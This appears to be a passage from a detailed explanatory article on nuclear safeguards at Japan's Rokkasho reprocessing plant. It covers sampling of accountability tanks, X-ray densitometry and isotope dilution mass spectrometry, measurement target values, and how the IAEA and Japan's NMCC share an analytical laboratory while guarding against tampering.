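The gauges can also go wrong. JNFL's most important tank for this purpose is the input accountability tank, where the dissolved fuel gets its first accurate measurement. The Japanese built an exact copy for tests before installing the real one. During commissioning, however, the sheaths that held the dip tubes steady during mixing were found to be trapping air bubbles and falsifying the pressure readings. The IAEA asked for a change, and the operator had to cut the sheaths away at great cost. A fault like that affects the measured volume as well as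 the density, so inspectors who compare two readings from the same faulty tubes may not notice it.

The sampling line between the tank and the needle can also introduce error because it holds liquid left from the previous sample, so the operator first rinses it with fresh liquid from the tank. If rinsing were incomplete and 5% of the liquid in the vial came from an earlier batch with 10% less plutonium per litre, the result would be 0.5% too low. Evaporation has the opposite effect. A 10 g sample that loses 0.05 g of water will seem about 0.5% more concentrated than the tank. These errors are small, but the inspectors are trying to detect discrepancies of 1% or less. Ehinger and Johnson recommend that designers of future plants re-examine how the sampling system affects the samples, including through evaporation.

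The inspectors cannot supervise the mixing of every batch. The IAEA advises designers to expect that it will periodically watch samples being drawn, check that they are homogeneous and assess how uniform the bulk material is. This tests the operator's procedure only when inspectors are present. Otherwise they assume that the operator follows the same procedure, with some support from the continuous data on the tanks. I think this is the weakest part of the process, because the ASAS record could be flawless even if the tank was badly mixed.

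### Why random samples are hard to take

Inspectors would like to sample at random and at short notice. If the operator cannot predict which tanks they will choose, it has to declare all of them honestly, and a few samples can then support conclusions about many tanks. These samples are also a good check on whether the other monitoring equipment is giving accurate readings.

The sampling network makes this difficult. Ehinger and Johnson consider it far better than any earlier system, but it can sample only a few vessels at once, it follows a programme, and its users have to plan their samples well in advance. It also constrains the operator. JNFL planned extensively and ran simulations to work out how to take stock of the whole process at one moment, and Johnson and Ehinger write that the inflexible sampling system was always a hindrance.

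The original plan was a monthly check. The operator would declare what was in every vessel at an agreed cut-off time, and the inspectors would verify the declaration by sampling enough vessels at random. They could not get enough samples at one time for a statistically valid check, so the IAEA moved to smaller samplings about every ten days. It also schedules the cut-off for a time when most of the plutonium is in vessels that the inspectors can verify, instead of in pipes and extraction columns.

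An invented case gives an idea of what this trade costs. Suppose that there are 90 vessels, that the declaration for one of them is false, and that a sample from that vessel would always reveal it. One monthly sampling of 45 vessels, chosen at random, would find it with a probability of 45 ÷ 90, or 50%. A sampling of 15 vessels would find it with a probability of only 17%, but there are three of them a month. If the false declaration persists and the inspectors make a fresh random choice each time, the chance of finding it within the month is

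1 − (75 ÷ 90)³ = 42%

The smaller samplings are almost as effective against a discrepancy that lasts, and they may find it after ten days instead of thirty. They do much worse if it exists at only one of the three cut-off times, when the chance of finding it is 17%. Fifteen samples every ten days is also a generous number. The laboratory can analyse 350 samples a year, which over 200 days of operation would allow 17 or 18 per ten-day period, and some of those have to come from the tanks where batches enter and leave the process.

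All these percentages depend on the operator not knowing which vessels the inspectors will choose. At Rokkasho the operator receives a schedule and sends the jugs, so it knows the chosen vessels before sampling begins. A scheduled sample is still a good test of the vessel it comes from, but it is much weaker evidence about the 75 unsampled vessels. The inspectors depend on the plant's other monitoring for those, and none of it measures concentration.

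Inspectors can learn more from a small number of samples by running additional analyses on some of them. At Rokkasho, they also follow neptunium, another element in spent fuel, to confirm that the operator is not separating it without declaring it. According to the IAEA, this usually means analysing a random selection of the existing safeguards samples for neptunium. Inspectors only occasionally need samples from places they do not normally visit. The operator may know which tank a sample came from without knowing which further analysis inspectors will run on it, so the laboratory work can restore some of the unpredictability lost through the sampling system.

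Safeguards at the plant began on 31 March 2006, according to *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (2019), a paper from JNFL and the American arm of the nuclear company Orano. The plant has never run at full load, so inspectors have not yet used the ten-day schedule under the conditions it is meant for. Their jugs will compete most with the operator's when the plant is busy.

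## Measuring uranium and plutonium in the samples

Once a jug reaches the OSL, the analysts measure how many grams of uranium and plutonium each litre of the liquid contains. They also measure the mix of isotopes, the varieties of an element whose atoms differ in mass. Reactor plutonium contains five isotopes, in proportions that depend on how heavily the reactor used the fuel.

*The safeguards analysis applied to the RRP*, a 2004 paper by NMCC staff, gives dissolved spent fuel and plutonium nitrate solution as examples of what the planned laboratory would analyse. Dissolved spent fuel is harder to analyse. A litre typically holds about 200 g of uranium and only 2 g of plutonium, along with fission products that require analysts to work behind heavy shielding, in a hot cell. Plutonium nitrate, the product of purification, is nearly free of uranium and fission products, so analysts can work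 on it in a glove box, a sealed cabinet with gloves built into the wall. The plant also makes mixed solutions of uranium and plutonium just before denitration.

The laboratory's hybrid K-edge densitometer (HKED) shines X-rays through the liquid and gives a result in little more than an hour. Isotope dilution mass spectrometry (IDMS), which the laboratory also uses, is more accurate but normally requires a good deal of chemistry first. Kim, Bosko and Nakazawa, in *A rapid determination of high concentration Pu in safeguards samples*, describe K-edge densitometry as the laboratory's priority method because it can deal with many samples quickly. The inspectors still need mass spectrometry for a significant proportion of the samples to meet their accuracy requirements. There seems to be no published rule for choosing between the methods.

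The choice between HKED and IDMS matters most for the plutonium in dissolved spent fuel. The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) gives target uncertainties for this measurement of 0.94% for HKED and 0.28% for IDMS at its best. These are relative standard deviations, so about two results in three should fall within that percentage of the true value. For the uranium in the same solution, both figures are 0.28%. ASTM, an American standards body, calls the precision of HKED comparable to that of chemical analysis, which is fair for uranium but not for plutonium, the element inspectors care about most.

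### X-rays on either side of the K-edge

Herbert Ottmar and Heinrich Eberle developed the HKED at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre in the late 1970s and the 1980s. Euratom installed one at La Hague in November 1989. Ottmar and Eberle wrote in *The Hybrid K-Edge/K-XRF Densitometer* (1991) that inspectors could now, for the first time, check a reprocessing plant's input on site and in good time.

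The method relies on the electrons closest to an atom's nucleus, in the K shell. Knocking one out takes 115.6 kiloelectronvolts (keV) in uranium and 121.8 keV in plutonium. An X-ray just below 115.6 keV can't knock a K-shell electron out of uranium and has a fair chance of passing through the sample. Just above that energy, uranium absorbs X-rays far more strongly. This jump in absorption is the K-edge, and the more uranium there is in the beam, the larger the drop in the X-rays that get through.

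Other materials in the beam, such as the acid and the glass, absorb almost equally on both sides of the edge. Dividing one transmission by the other therefore cancels nearly all of their effect:

T₋ ÷ T₊ = e^(Δμ × ρ × d)

Here T₋ and T₊ are the fractions of X-rays that get through just below and just above the edge, ρ is the uranium concentration, d is the thickness of the liquid, and Δμ is the increase in uranium's absorption coefficient between the two energies. Solving for the concentration in grams per litre gives

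ρ = 1000 × ln(T₋ ÷ T₊) ÷ (Δμ × d)

Ottmar and Eberle take the two transmissions at about 113.3 and 117.3 keV, where tables of absorption coefficients give Δμ = 3.33 cm² per gram. Their glass cell is 2 cm thick. Suppose 3.79 times as many X-rays get through below the edge as above it. The natural logarithm of 3.79 is 1.332, so

ρ = 1000 × 1.332 ÷ (3.33 × 2) = 200 g of uranium per litre

In practice, analysts determine Δμ for each instrument by measuring solutions of known concentration. Those concentrations come from chemical analysis, which Ottmar and Eberle assume is good to 0.1%, and the X-ray instrument cannot be more accurate than that analysis.

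The method works best on concentrated solutions. At 20 g of uranium per litre, the transmission ratio would be only 1.14, and the random error from counting X-rays for 1,000 seconds would be about 1.1%. At 200 g per litre, the error is 0.21%.

The procedure is simple enough for non-specialists. In the La Hague instrument, about a millilitre of solution goes into the glass cell and another into a thin plastic vial, and a small sledge carries both out of the shielded cell to the X-ray tube. The tube needs 5 to 20 minutes to warm up. The instrument then makes three counts of 1,000 seconds each, which take about 70 minutes because the detector cannot register anything for part of the time. At Rokkasho's expected 350 samples a year, that would be only about 420 hours of measuring, so the instrument's speed is unlikely to limit the laboratory.

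Several things can still cause errors. Both vials are open, so the liquid evaporates if the samples have to wait. A cell that tilts in its holder lengthens the X-rays' path and makes the result too high, although Ottmar and Eberle put this effect below 0.1%. An error of one degree in the sample's temperature shifts the result by 0.05%. Fission products make the uranium reading about 0.15% too low, but the software corrects for this. Ottmar and Eberle put the combined error from all sources at 0.25 to 0.30% for uranium.

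### Finding the plutonium

Plutonium has its own K-edge, but at 2 g per litre the step is practically invisible, so the "hybrid" part of the instrument uses X-ray fluorescence instead. A second beam from the same tube hits the plastic vial and knocks K-shell electrons out of both metals. When other electrons fill the gaps, the atoms emit X-rays, and a detector counts those from each metal. The strongest line is at about 98.4 keV for uranium and 103.7 keV for plutonium.

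The ratio of the two counts isn't yet the ratio of the two metals. The beam excites uranium about one and a half times as readily as plutonium, and the detector is not equally sensitive at the two energies, so the software applies a calibration factor and a correction for the detector. The result is the ratio of uranium to plutonium by weight, and the K-edge measurement supplies the uranium:

plutonium concentration = uranium concentration ÷ (uranium-to-plutonium ratio)

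A sample with 200 g of uranium per litre and a uranium-to-plutonium ratio of 100 contains 2 g of plutonium per litre. A percentage error in the uranium result causes the same percentage error in the plutonium result.

Most of the error comes from the scarcity of plutonium. Only about one in a thousand of the X-rays the detector records belongs to the plutonium line. That gives 30,000 to 50,000 counts in 1,000 seconds, on top of a background of about the same size, so the random error is about 0.8% for one measurement and 0.5% for the average of three. Ottmar and Eberle put the total error for plutonium at about 0.7%. Halving the counting error would take four times as long.

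The tube voltage also has to be steady, because a change of 1 kilovolt in 150 would alter the measured ratio by 1.1%. The software determines the actual voltage from the highest X-ray energy in the spectrum. To catch slow drift, inspectors regularly measure a sealed uranium solution and a mixed oxide pellet whose composition hardly changes. Over the first seven months at La Hague, 52 measurements of the pellet scattered by 0.27%, slightly more than the 0.24% expected from counting statistics alone.

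The instrument can also use either method alone. Venkataraman, Shah and Smith (2024), in *Application of Hybrid K-Edge Densitometry in Reprocessing Facilities*, a guide from the US Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recommend the K-edge for uranium or plutonium at 50 to 400 g per litre, and fluorescence for solutions too dilute for the K-edge. Analysts can therefore measure a concentrated plutonium nitrate sample at plutonium's own edge and avoid the weak fluorescence signal.

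The accuracy of a K-edge measurement depends on procedure as well as on the instrument. Venkataraman and colleagues report that the operator's control laboratory at La Hague makes about 16,000 K-edge analyses a year, most of them automatically and directly in the sampling jugs. The laboratory's stated uncertainty for process samples is "better than 5%" at two standard deviations, which is adequate for running a plant but far too imprecise for verifying its accounts. Inspectors reduce the uncertainty to below 1% by counting for longer, using a cell of precisely known thickness and controlling the calibration.

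### Counting atoms with a spike

IDMS works rather like estimating the number of fish in a pond by releasing a known number of marked fish and seeing what share of the next catch is marked. Instead of marked fish, chemists add a known amount of an isotope that is scarce in the sample, which they call a spike.

1. An analyst weighs a portion of the sample.
2. The analyst adds a weighed amount of spike, whose plutonium content and isotopic make-up a reference laboratory has certified.
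3. Chemical treatment brings the plutonium from the sample and from the spike into the same chemical form, so that they behave identically from then on.
4. The analyst separates the plutonium from uranium, americium and fission products.
5. A small drop of the purified plutonium goes onto a metal filament and dries. Inside a thermal ionisation mass spectrometer (TIMS), an electric current heats the filament until atoms leave it as charged particles. A magnet bends the paths of the light ones more than those of the heavy ones, and detectors count each mass.
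6. The analyst measures a second portion without any spike, to learn the sample's own mix of isotopes.

The calculation compares two isotopes. Let *n* be the unknown number of plutonium atoms in the sample and *s* the known number in the spike. Plutonium-239 and plutonium-242 make up fractions *A* and *B* of the sample's plutonium, and *A*ₛ and *B*ₛ of the spike's. The ratio of plutonium-242 to plutonium-239 in the mixture is then

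R = (nB + sBₛ) ÷ (nA + sAₛ)

and solving for *n* gives the isotope dilution equation:

n = s × (Bₛ − R × Aₛ) ÷ (R × A − B)

Take a millilitre of dissolved fuel in which 70% of the plutonium is plutonium-239 and 3% is plutonium-242, roughly what Ottmar and Eberle list for fuel of medium use. The analyst adds 2.00 micromoles of pure plutonium-242 (a micromole is a fixed number of atoms, about 6 × 10¹⁷), and the spectrometer gives R = 0.385. Since the spike contains no plutonium-239,

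n = 2.00 ÷ (0.385 × 0.70 − 0.03) = 8.35 micromoles

At an average atomic mass of 239.45, that is 2.00 mg of plutonium in the millilitre, or 2 g per litre. These numbers are invented, and a real laboratory would weigh the sample instead of relying on its volume.

Losses after mixing do not affect the result, which is the method's main advantage. If a third of the plutonium sticks to the glassware during separation, a third of each isotope is lost and R is still 0.385. But if the vial holds 1% less spike than its certificate states, the result will be 1% too high. Accuracy therefore depends more on the certificate and the weighing than on how completely the chemist recovers the plutonium.

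ISO (2021), the international standard for measuring uranium and plutonium by TIMS, covers dissolved spent fuel and a reprocessing plant's final products. It allows laboratories to adapt the spike and the separation to the fuel.

### Why the uranium has to come out

A mass spectrometer sorts atoms by mass, so it can't separate isotopes of different elements that have nearly the same mass. Uranium-238 and plutonium-238 differ by only a few parts in a million and land in the same detector. Kim and colleagues write that IDMS has always required separating the elements first because of this pair and another, americium-241 and plutonium-241. Americium-241 forms when plutonium-241 decays, so some is present even in newly purified plutonium.

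In dissolved spent fuel, the uranium-238 signal overwhelms the plutonium-238 signal at mass 238. The fuel contains 100 times as much uranium as plutonium, and plutonium-238 makes up perhaps 1% of the plutonium, so there are almost 10,000 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of plutonium-238.

Kim and colleagues, who work for the IAEA and NMCC, call the separation cumbersome and time-consuming, though no one has published how many hours it adds at Rokkasho. They warn that if the X-ray instrument failed and every sample had to go through IDMS, the laboratory might not report results in time for the inspectors' checks.

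### Doing without the separation

Chemists at Rokkasho and Seibersdorf looked for ways to skip the separation. In work published in 2013, they prepared synthetic mixtures ranging from ten times as much plutonium as uranium to 100 times as much uranium as plutonium, and measured them unseparated in both laboratories with the same type of mass spectrometer.

The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 matters most for safeguards at the plant. Even with 100 parts of uranium to one of plutonium, the measured ratio differed from the certified value by no more than 0.01%. The current target for that ratio is 0.11%. The uranium results were less accurate because plutonium-238 adds to the signal at mass 238, which can significantly distort the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in samples with a lot of plutonium.

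An accurate 240-to-239 ratio is not enough to calculate the total plutonium, because the total includes plutonium-238 and plutonium-241, which the mass spectrometer still can't measure in an unseparated sample. The method Kim and colleagues presented at an IAEA symposium in 2018 measures those two by gamma spectroscopy. Both isotopes emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, and a germanium detector distinguishes them by energy instead of mass, so uranium-238 no longer interferes. Plutonium-242 emits too little gamma radiation for this to work, but the mass spectrometer measures it well. The analysts therefore take the 238-to-239 and 241-to-239 ratios from the gamma detector and the 240-to-239 and 242-to-239 ratios from TIMS, and use all four in the isotope dilution calculation.

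Gamma spectroscopy is the less precise technique, but it only has to measure the minor isotopes. If plutonium-238 makes up 2% of the plutonium, a 2% error in measuring it changes the total by 0.04%. Plutonium-241 needs more care because it can make up 12% of the plutonium in fuel that has spent a long time in the reactor, and the same 2% error would then change the total by 0.24%.

The test covered 182 samples of pure plutonium solution and 74 mixed samples with one to two parts of uranium per part of plutonium, all collected at Rokkasho between 2010 and 2017. Compared with conventional IDMS, the combined method was biased by no more than 0.15% for the pure samples and 0.10% for the mixed ones. An improved version, published in 2021, reduced the bias to below 0.01% for both.

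The 0.01% bias is an average difference over many samples, and a single analysis can be much further out. If individual comparisons scattered by 0.2%, even the average of 182 of them would be uncertain by about 0.015%. The two methods also share a mass spectrometer, and probably the spikes too, so an error in a spike's certificate would affect both equally and not show up in the comparison. The result is good evidence that omitting the separation does no harm, which is what the analysts wanted to know, but it doesn't show that the laboratory can measure the plutonium content to within 0.01%.

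None of the 256 samples in the 2018 test was dissolved spent fuel. Gamma rays from the fission products in that solution would probably mask those from the plutonium, so the shortcut does not help with the solution that HKED measures least accurately.

### How accurate a laboratory should be

The International Target Values began in 1979 as a European list of what analysts could reasonably achieve. The IAEA published its first international edition in 1993 and revised it in 2000, 2010 and, most recently, 2022. The IAEA defines a target value as the uncertainty that a typical facility laboratory should achieve on one sample under normal conditions. Target values are goals with no regulatory force.

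The starting figures come from the IAEA's records. For more than 30 years it has stored inspectors' results next to the values that states declared for the same material, and its statisticians use the differences to estimate the size of the errors. Specialists from laboratories, inspectorates and plants then review the estimates. Because they are based on actual differences, the estimates include errors that nobody has thought of, which a laboratory's own error budget would leave out. This may explain why the current target for plutonium by HKED (0.94%) is looser than the 0.7% that the instrument's developers calculated in 1991.

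People whose measurements are judged against the targets also help to set them. The IAEA consulted NMCC's specialists in Tokyo in 2019, and 原, 加藤 and 髙村 (2021), one of whom works at NMCC's Rokkasho centre, describe a presentation that NMCC gave about the targets in November 2020 in *「第4回保障措置の統計手法に関する技術会合」参加報告* ("Report on attending the fourth technical meeting on statistical methods for safeguards"). This is less of a concern because the estimates start from measured differences, and there is some outside evidence that the targets are realistic. In JRC-IRMM's *REIMEP-17*, a European comparison, laboratories analysed the same synthetic input solution without being told the correct values, and the results of the nine that reported generally met the 2010 targets.

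The table gives the current values, in per cent, for the methods used at Rokkasho.

| Method and material | Element | Random | Systematic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HKED, dissolved spent fuel | Uranium | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| HKED, dissolved spent fuel | Plutonium | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| K-edge alone, concentrated plutonium solution | Plutonium | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| IDMS in a hot cell, undiluted sample | Either | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
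| IDMS in a hot cell, diluted sample or spike | Either | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| IDMS in a glove box, undiluted sample | Either | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| IDMS in a glove box, diluted sample or spike | Either | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 |

NMCC planned the laboratory to meet the targets in the 2000 edition. The current tables don't repeat those figures, so they don't show whether the targets have tightened since.

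At the 2010 revision, experts disagreed over the separate columns for random and systematic error. Chemists who followed the general international guide to measurement uncertainty wanted a single total for each result. The statisticians who evaluate plants' balances insisted on keeping the two errors separate, because they add up differently over many batches. The compromise was to keep both columns and add one for the total.

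The split between random and systematic error shows what each method is good for at Rokkasho. This example uses the 80 kg batches from the earlier illustration, 100 a year at full capacity, and counts only the errors in measuring the plutonium that enters the process. Besides the analysis, taking the sample has target values of 0.3% random and 0.2% systematic error, and measuring the volume in a modern accountability tank has target values of 0.05% and 0.1%.

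| Source of error | Random, over 100 batches | Systematic, if it stays the same all year |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis by HKED | 6.4 kg | 40 kg |
| Analysis by IDMS, undiluted | 1.6 kg | 16 kg |
| Taking the sample | 2.4 kg | 16 kg |
| Measuring the volume | 0.4 kg | 8 kg |

HKED is nearly good enough for the ten-day checks. Five batches, or 400 kg, would have a combined uncertainty of about 2.7 kg, so a sudden loss of 8 kg would be three standard deviations. With IDMS it would be almost six, but the result would come later.

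Over a full year, the combined systematic error would be about 44 kg with HKED and 24 kg with IDMS, both well above 8 kg. These figures are pessimistic because analysts recalibrate and open new batches of spike during the year. If they did so ten times, using reference materials with independent errors, the 16 kg from IDMS would shrink to about 5 kg. The 16 kg from sampling would remain. The IAEA attributes it to evaporation while air lifts the solution to the sampling point, which the laboratory cannot control.

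## Two inspectorates in one laboratory

The IAEA and Japan's own inspectorate share the laboratory's X-ray instrument and mass spectrometers. This is awkward because the IAEA is there to check whether the Japanese government is keeping its safeguards commitments, and the government's analysts work beside the IAEA's on the same samples.

### Who works there

The Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC) supplies most of the staff whose numbers are public. *The Role of NMCC in Japanese SSAC* (Naito, 2010), a presentation by NMCC's president at the time, lists 18 analysts at Rokkasho and 13 at NMCC's other laboratory, in Tokai. NMCC has since given an undated total of 40 chemical analysts for the two laboratories. If the proportions have stayed the same, about 23 of them are at Rokkasho.

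That is more people than the analyses alone would seem to need. The European analysts who travel to La Hague finish five to seven samples per analyst-week, and at that pace the 350 samples a year expected at Rokkasho would occupy fewer than two people. NMCC's staff also run the laboratory all year, maintaining the equipment, keeping accounts of the nuclear material and taking responsibility for safety, and they have to stay in practice for a plant that has yet to start up. The science ministry of the day had the laboratory installed, and NMCC took part in its design, installation and licensing.

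Much less is known about the IAEA's team. The best public description is an undated IAEA job advertisement, *Safeguards Inspector (Radioanalyst)(P3)*. The analyst joins a team managed by the IAEA's analytical office at Seibersdorf, separates uranium from plutonium, carries out isotope dilution, runs the HKED and the mass spectrometers, and works out the uncertainty of the results. The analyst is also a full safeguards inspector who visits other facilities, so the IAEA asks for knowledge of seals and cameras as well as chemistry. The IAEA's governing board must approve each inspector and the countries concerned must accept them, so Japan has a say in which IAEA analysts work at Rokkasho.

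The IAEA has not published the size of this team, but the advertisement allows a rough guess. The post is in Tokyo and involves more than 100 days of travel a year. If each analyst spent 100 of the year's 240 or so working days at Rokkasho, keeping one IAEA analyst in the laboratory every working day would take two or three such posts, and keeping two there would take about five. Some of the travel must be for inspections elsewhere, which would raise these numbers, but analysts who travel for more than 100 days would lower them.

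The table sets out what each party contributes. JNFL's part and the safety rules need some explanation, which follows.

| Party | People | Contribution | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMCC | 18 analysts in 2010 | Daily running, analysis, safety, evaluation for the state | Current number at Rokkasho, shifts |
| IAEA | Analysts based in Tokyo, managed from Seibersdorf | Sampling plan, analysis, protection of its own results, evaluation for the IAEA | Number on site |
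| JNFL | Staff and contractors working on shared equipment | The surrounding building, ventilation, sampling network | What it charges, if anything |
| Japanese government | Officials who instruct NMCC | The installation, most of NMCC's budget | The laboratory's share of the budget |

The division of labour on a single sample isn't clear either. One of the IAEA analyst's duties is to "perform or observe" work in the hot cells that "facility operators" do with remote manipulators. The advertisement doesn't identify the operators' employer. Whoever employs them, an IAEA analyst will sometimes watch someone else prepare the IAEA's sample.

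No shift pattern for the laboratory seems to be public. An NMCC recruitment notice for inspectors, who are separate from the analysts, lists working hours of 9:00 to 17:30 with weekends off. At the older Tokai plant, the IAEA kept one inspector on each of three shifts whenever the plant was running. If the laboratory's chemists left at 17:30, the ten-day checks could still be done, but a sample that arrived at night would wait until morning, and somebody would have to guarantee that no one touched it.

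Training is a little better documented. The IAEA asks its analysts for at least five years' relevant experience and prefers people who have used hot cells with highly radioactive samples. A June 2026 list of Japan's support tasks for the IAEA, published by the Nuclear Material Control Center, includes training for inspectors at the Rokkasho plant since September 2023 and technical support for the joint laboratory since April 2001. It also includes "cost-free experts", specialists whom a government pays for and lends to the IAEA. One is an actinide chemist, who studies uranium, plutonium and neighbouring elements, but the list doesn't connect that post to the laboratory.

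### Who is responsible for safety

NMCC is responsible for safety in the laboratory. Under its safety rules, the director of its Rokkasho centre must ensure, through an arrangement with the IAEA, that the IAEA's staff obey Japanese law and the laboratory's rules. A similar arrangement with JNFL covers the company's employees and contractors when they do safety work in the laboratory or on equipment the laboratory shares with the plant. So on safety matters, the IAEA's analysts are under the authority of an organisation that works for the state they are inspecting.

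On 11 November 2025, NMCC held an emergency drill for an accident during sample analysis. According to its summary, the response centre was in NMCC's own offices, while the scene of the accident was inside JNFL's plant. The laboratory also relies on JNFL's plant for ventilation. In 2019, a Nuclear Regulation Authority inspection looked at the laboratory's plan for stopping the spread of contamination if that ventilation fails.

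These arrangements are reasonable, since a radiochemistry laboratory needs one organisation in charge of safety. But in a real evacuation, the IAEA's analysts would have to leave at NMCC's request, with their samples and instruments still inside. Protection against tampering therefore has to work when nobody from the IAEA is in the room, at night as well as in an emergency.

### What the IAEA has to be sure of

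How much the Japanese presence matters depends on who might be diverting plutonium. If somebody at JNFL were taking it without the government's knowledge, NMCC would be a second inspector with a strong reason to catch them. If the government wanted the plutonium, NMCC's staff would be in a hard position, because NMCC takes instructions from JSGO and reports its results to it. The IAEA has concluded every year since 2003 that all of Japan's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. But it can't rely on that record to relax its precautions, because the laboratory's results are part of the evidence for those conclusions.

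Ehinger and Johnson list the assurances inspectors need from any equipment they share with the state or the operator. One is that the data come from a known source and that nobody has altered, removed or substituted them. In the laboratory, this means that a plutonium result belongs to the sample named in the record and that the number in the IAEA's database is the one the instrument produced. Ehinger and Johnson want data from unattended equipment to meet the same standard of confidence that banks and intelligence agencies demand for sensitive messages.

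They also want assurance that the operator can't use data from shared equipment to shape its declarations. If the operator found out what the inspectors measured, it could adjust its own figures, even though every number in the IAEA's database was genuine.

The last assurance is that the state cannot combine its knowledge of the equipment and the data with the operator's help to defeat the checks, or to obstruct an investigation when something looks wrong. Such knowledge can be quite ordinary. Suppose an analyst told the operator which samples would get only the quick X-ray measurement and which would also go through IDMS. Going by the target values for plutonium in dissolved fuel, a concentration that the operator had understated by 1% would be about one standard deviation out with the X-ray method, which is unremarkable, but more than three and a half out with IDMS at its best. An operator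 with that information would falsify only the samples that were getting the X-ray measurement alone.

Encryption doesn't help here, because nobody has tampered with the data. The problem calls for limits on what each side's staff know in advance, which are hard to arrange among colleagues in a small laboratory. The IAEA, JSGO and NMCC also hold daily meetings at the plant, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority. Two inspectorates that share one set of hot cells can't avoid some such coordination.

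### Keeping the results separate

Ehinger and Johnson's requirements for a joint laboratory begin with custody. ASAS tracks the vials until they arrive, and from then on the IAEA has to maintain continuity of knowledge of both the samples and the analyses. Somebody could interfere with an analysis at several points, such as the weighing, the addition of the spike, the drop on the filament and the entry of the result. An IAEA analyst who does these steps personally needs little other evidence that nobody interfered, but one who only watches has to know what to look for, which may be why the IAEA recruits experienced chemists for a job that is partly observation.

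Each party must also be able to trust the measurement systems and their software. The K-edge calculation divides by a calibration constant, 3.33 in the earlier example, which somebody has to type into a computer. Changing it to 3.36 would lower every uranium and plutonium result by 0.9%, and the spectra would still look normal. Anyone who can edit the constant can bias a year's results in a few seconds, so the inspectors need to control the passwords, keep a record of changes and measure known samples regularly.

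Physical protection relies mainly on tamper-indicating enclosures, boxes that can't be opened without leaving a visible trace. The IAEA may add a seal, point a camera at the box, or run the cables through protected conduit. For cables, Johnson and Ehinger mention portable testers and optical time domain reflectometers, which send a pulse of light down a fibre and can reveal a splice from the reflections. For the data, they list encryption, passwords with different levels of access, and "sign and forward", which adds a digital signature to the data before other users get a copy. When the IAEA checks the signature, it will detect any later change to the data, as long as nobody tampered with the instrument before the signing.

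These protections suit an unattended detector better than a laboratory bench. A sealed box can protect a neutron counter for months, but a chemist has to open vials, change samples and recalibrate. Much of the equipment therefore can't stay sealed during use, and its protection depends on procedure. The IAEA's advertisement requires analysts to ensure that results come from "the appropriate authentication measures in force at the OSL", so such measures exist, but there seems to be no published list of them.

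Ehinger and Johnson add that a third party should test every safeguards system for vulnerabilities, including those that the IAEA uses alone. The tester tries to defeat the system, and should be independent because the designers may miss their own mistakes and the state and the operator have an interest in the result. No such test of the Rokkasho laboratory appears to be public. That is understandable, because a report on its weak points could help someone exploit them, but it means outsiders have to take the laboratory's protection on trust.

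Finally, the results have to reach the IAEA. Johnson and Ehinger want the laboratory to encrypt them and send them directly to the inspectors' data system, and they want that system to have no physical connection to the computers that run the plant. The separation also assures the operator that the inspectors' software can't interfere with the plant's process.

Accounts differ on how independently the two bodies analyse the samples. *Missions of the NMCC*, a page on the Nuclear Material Control Center's website, states that they do so independently, while the Nuclear Regulation Authority writes that they do so "jointly or independently" and that each evaluates the data on its own. The regulator's wording is more cautious and fits the 2004 plan, in which NMCC was to measure samples jointly with IAEA staff. Nobody has published the proportion of samples that the two bodies measure together.

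When the two inspectorates measure a sample jointly and evaluate it separately, they both rely on the same data. If the X-ray instrument reads 0.5% low, both will find 0.5% too little plutonium, and their agreement won't show that the result is right. Even two separate measurements would share the error if they used the same instrument and calibration. The IAEA therefore can't treat NMCC's result as confirmation of its own unless the two measurements differ in a way that could reveal a shared error, for example by using different methods or reference materials.

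### Why the operator has to declare first

The IAEA normally withholds its results from the operator and the state until the operator has made its declaration. This policy is easiest to understand if the inspectors' instrument has a small error.

Suppose JNFL's laboratory correctly finds 80.0 kg of plutonium in each batch, and the inspectors' instrument reads 0.5% low, which is the target value for the systematic error of the X-ray method, so the inspectors find 79.6 kg. The table, which ignores random errors, shows what would happen over 20 batches.

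| Invented case | Operator declares | Inspectors find | Gap per batch | Plutonium missing after 20 batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest operator, declares first | 80.0 kg | 79.6 kg | 0.4 kg | None |
| Dishonest operator, has seen the result | 79.6 kg | 79.6 kg | None | 8 kg |
| Dishonest operator, declares first, and the instrument reads 0.5% high instead | 79.6 kg | 80.4 kg | 0.8 kg | 8 kg |

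The honest operator produces a gap every time, which inspectors would investigate and eventually trace to a fault in their own instrument. A dishonest operator who has seen the inspectors' result produces no gap, and would take a significant quantity in about 40 days of operation at full capacity. An operator who has to declare first doesn't know whether the inspectors' instrument reads high or low, so the same theft may double the gap instead of closing it.

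Copying the inspectors' results does damage even if nobody is stealing material. If JNFL's laboratory had a fault and its staff adjusted their figures to match the inspectors', nobody would notice the fault, and it would continue to affect the figures for every batch the inspectors had not sampled.

The rule fixes the order of events for each declaration, but an operator who receives the results afterwards could still compare 20 old batches with its own figures and work out that the instrument reads low. Recalibration and the slower IDMS measurements would have to catch the error before the operator could use it. The policy also includes the word "normally", and Johnson and Ehinger don't say what the exceptions are.

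Applying the rule to the state is harder. One of their suggested protections is to delay the operator's and the state's access to data from shared equipment. That works for a detector that sends its readings to a computer, but not for the X-ray instrument, where an NMCC analyst can read the result as soon as the IAEA's analyst can. Even if the IAEA's own figure stayed secret, NMCC's measurement of the same sample on the same instrument would have the same 0.5% error and be just as useful to a cheat.

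The only reliable remedy is for JNFL to declare its figures before the laboratory measures anything. The X-ray instrument gives a result in little more than an hour, so JNFL would need to be quick, and Johnson and Ehinger ask for an accounting system that is "as efficient and responsive as possible". They accept that the fast declarations for the regular checks may have to rest on JNFL's process-control data, which are less accurate than a careful analysis. If JNFL then replaces its first figures with better ones, inspectors need to keep both and ask about any change that brings the figures closer to their own result. The public descriptions of Rokkasho don't mention how the parties handle such corrections.

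### What it cost to add protection late

Ehinger and Johnson are mostly critical of shared equipment at Rokkasho. The LASCAR forum had recommended sharing to save money and space, but they say it was difficult and expensive. Most of the shared systems were designed with little or no authentication, so meeting the IAEA's requirements meant refitting or altering installed equipment, which raised the total cost significantly. They think early consultation and proper vulnerability tests would have avoided much of this. The inspectors' data system also started too late, and JNFL had to change the format of its declarations and the way it sent them.

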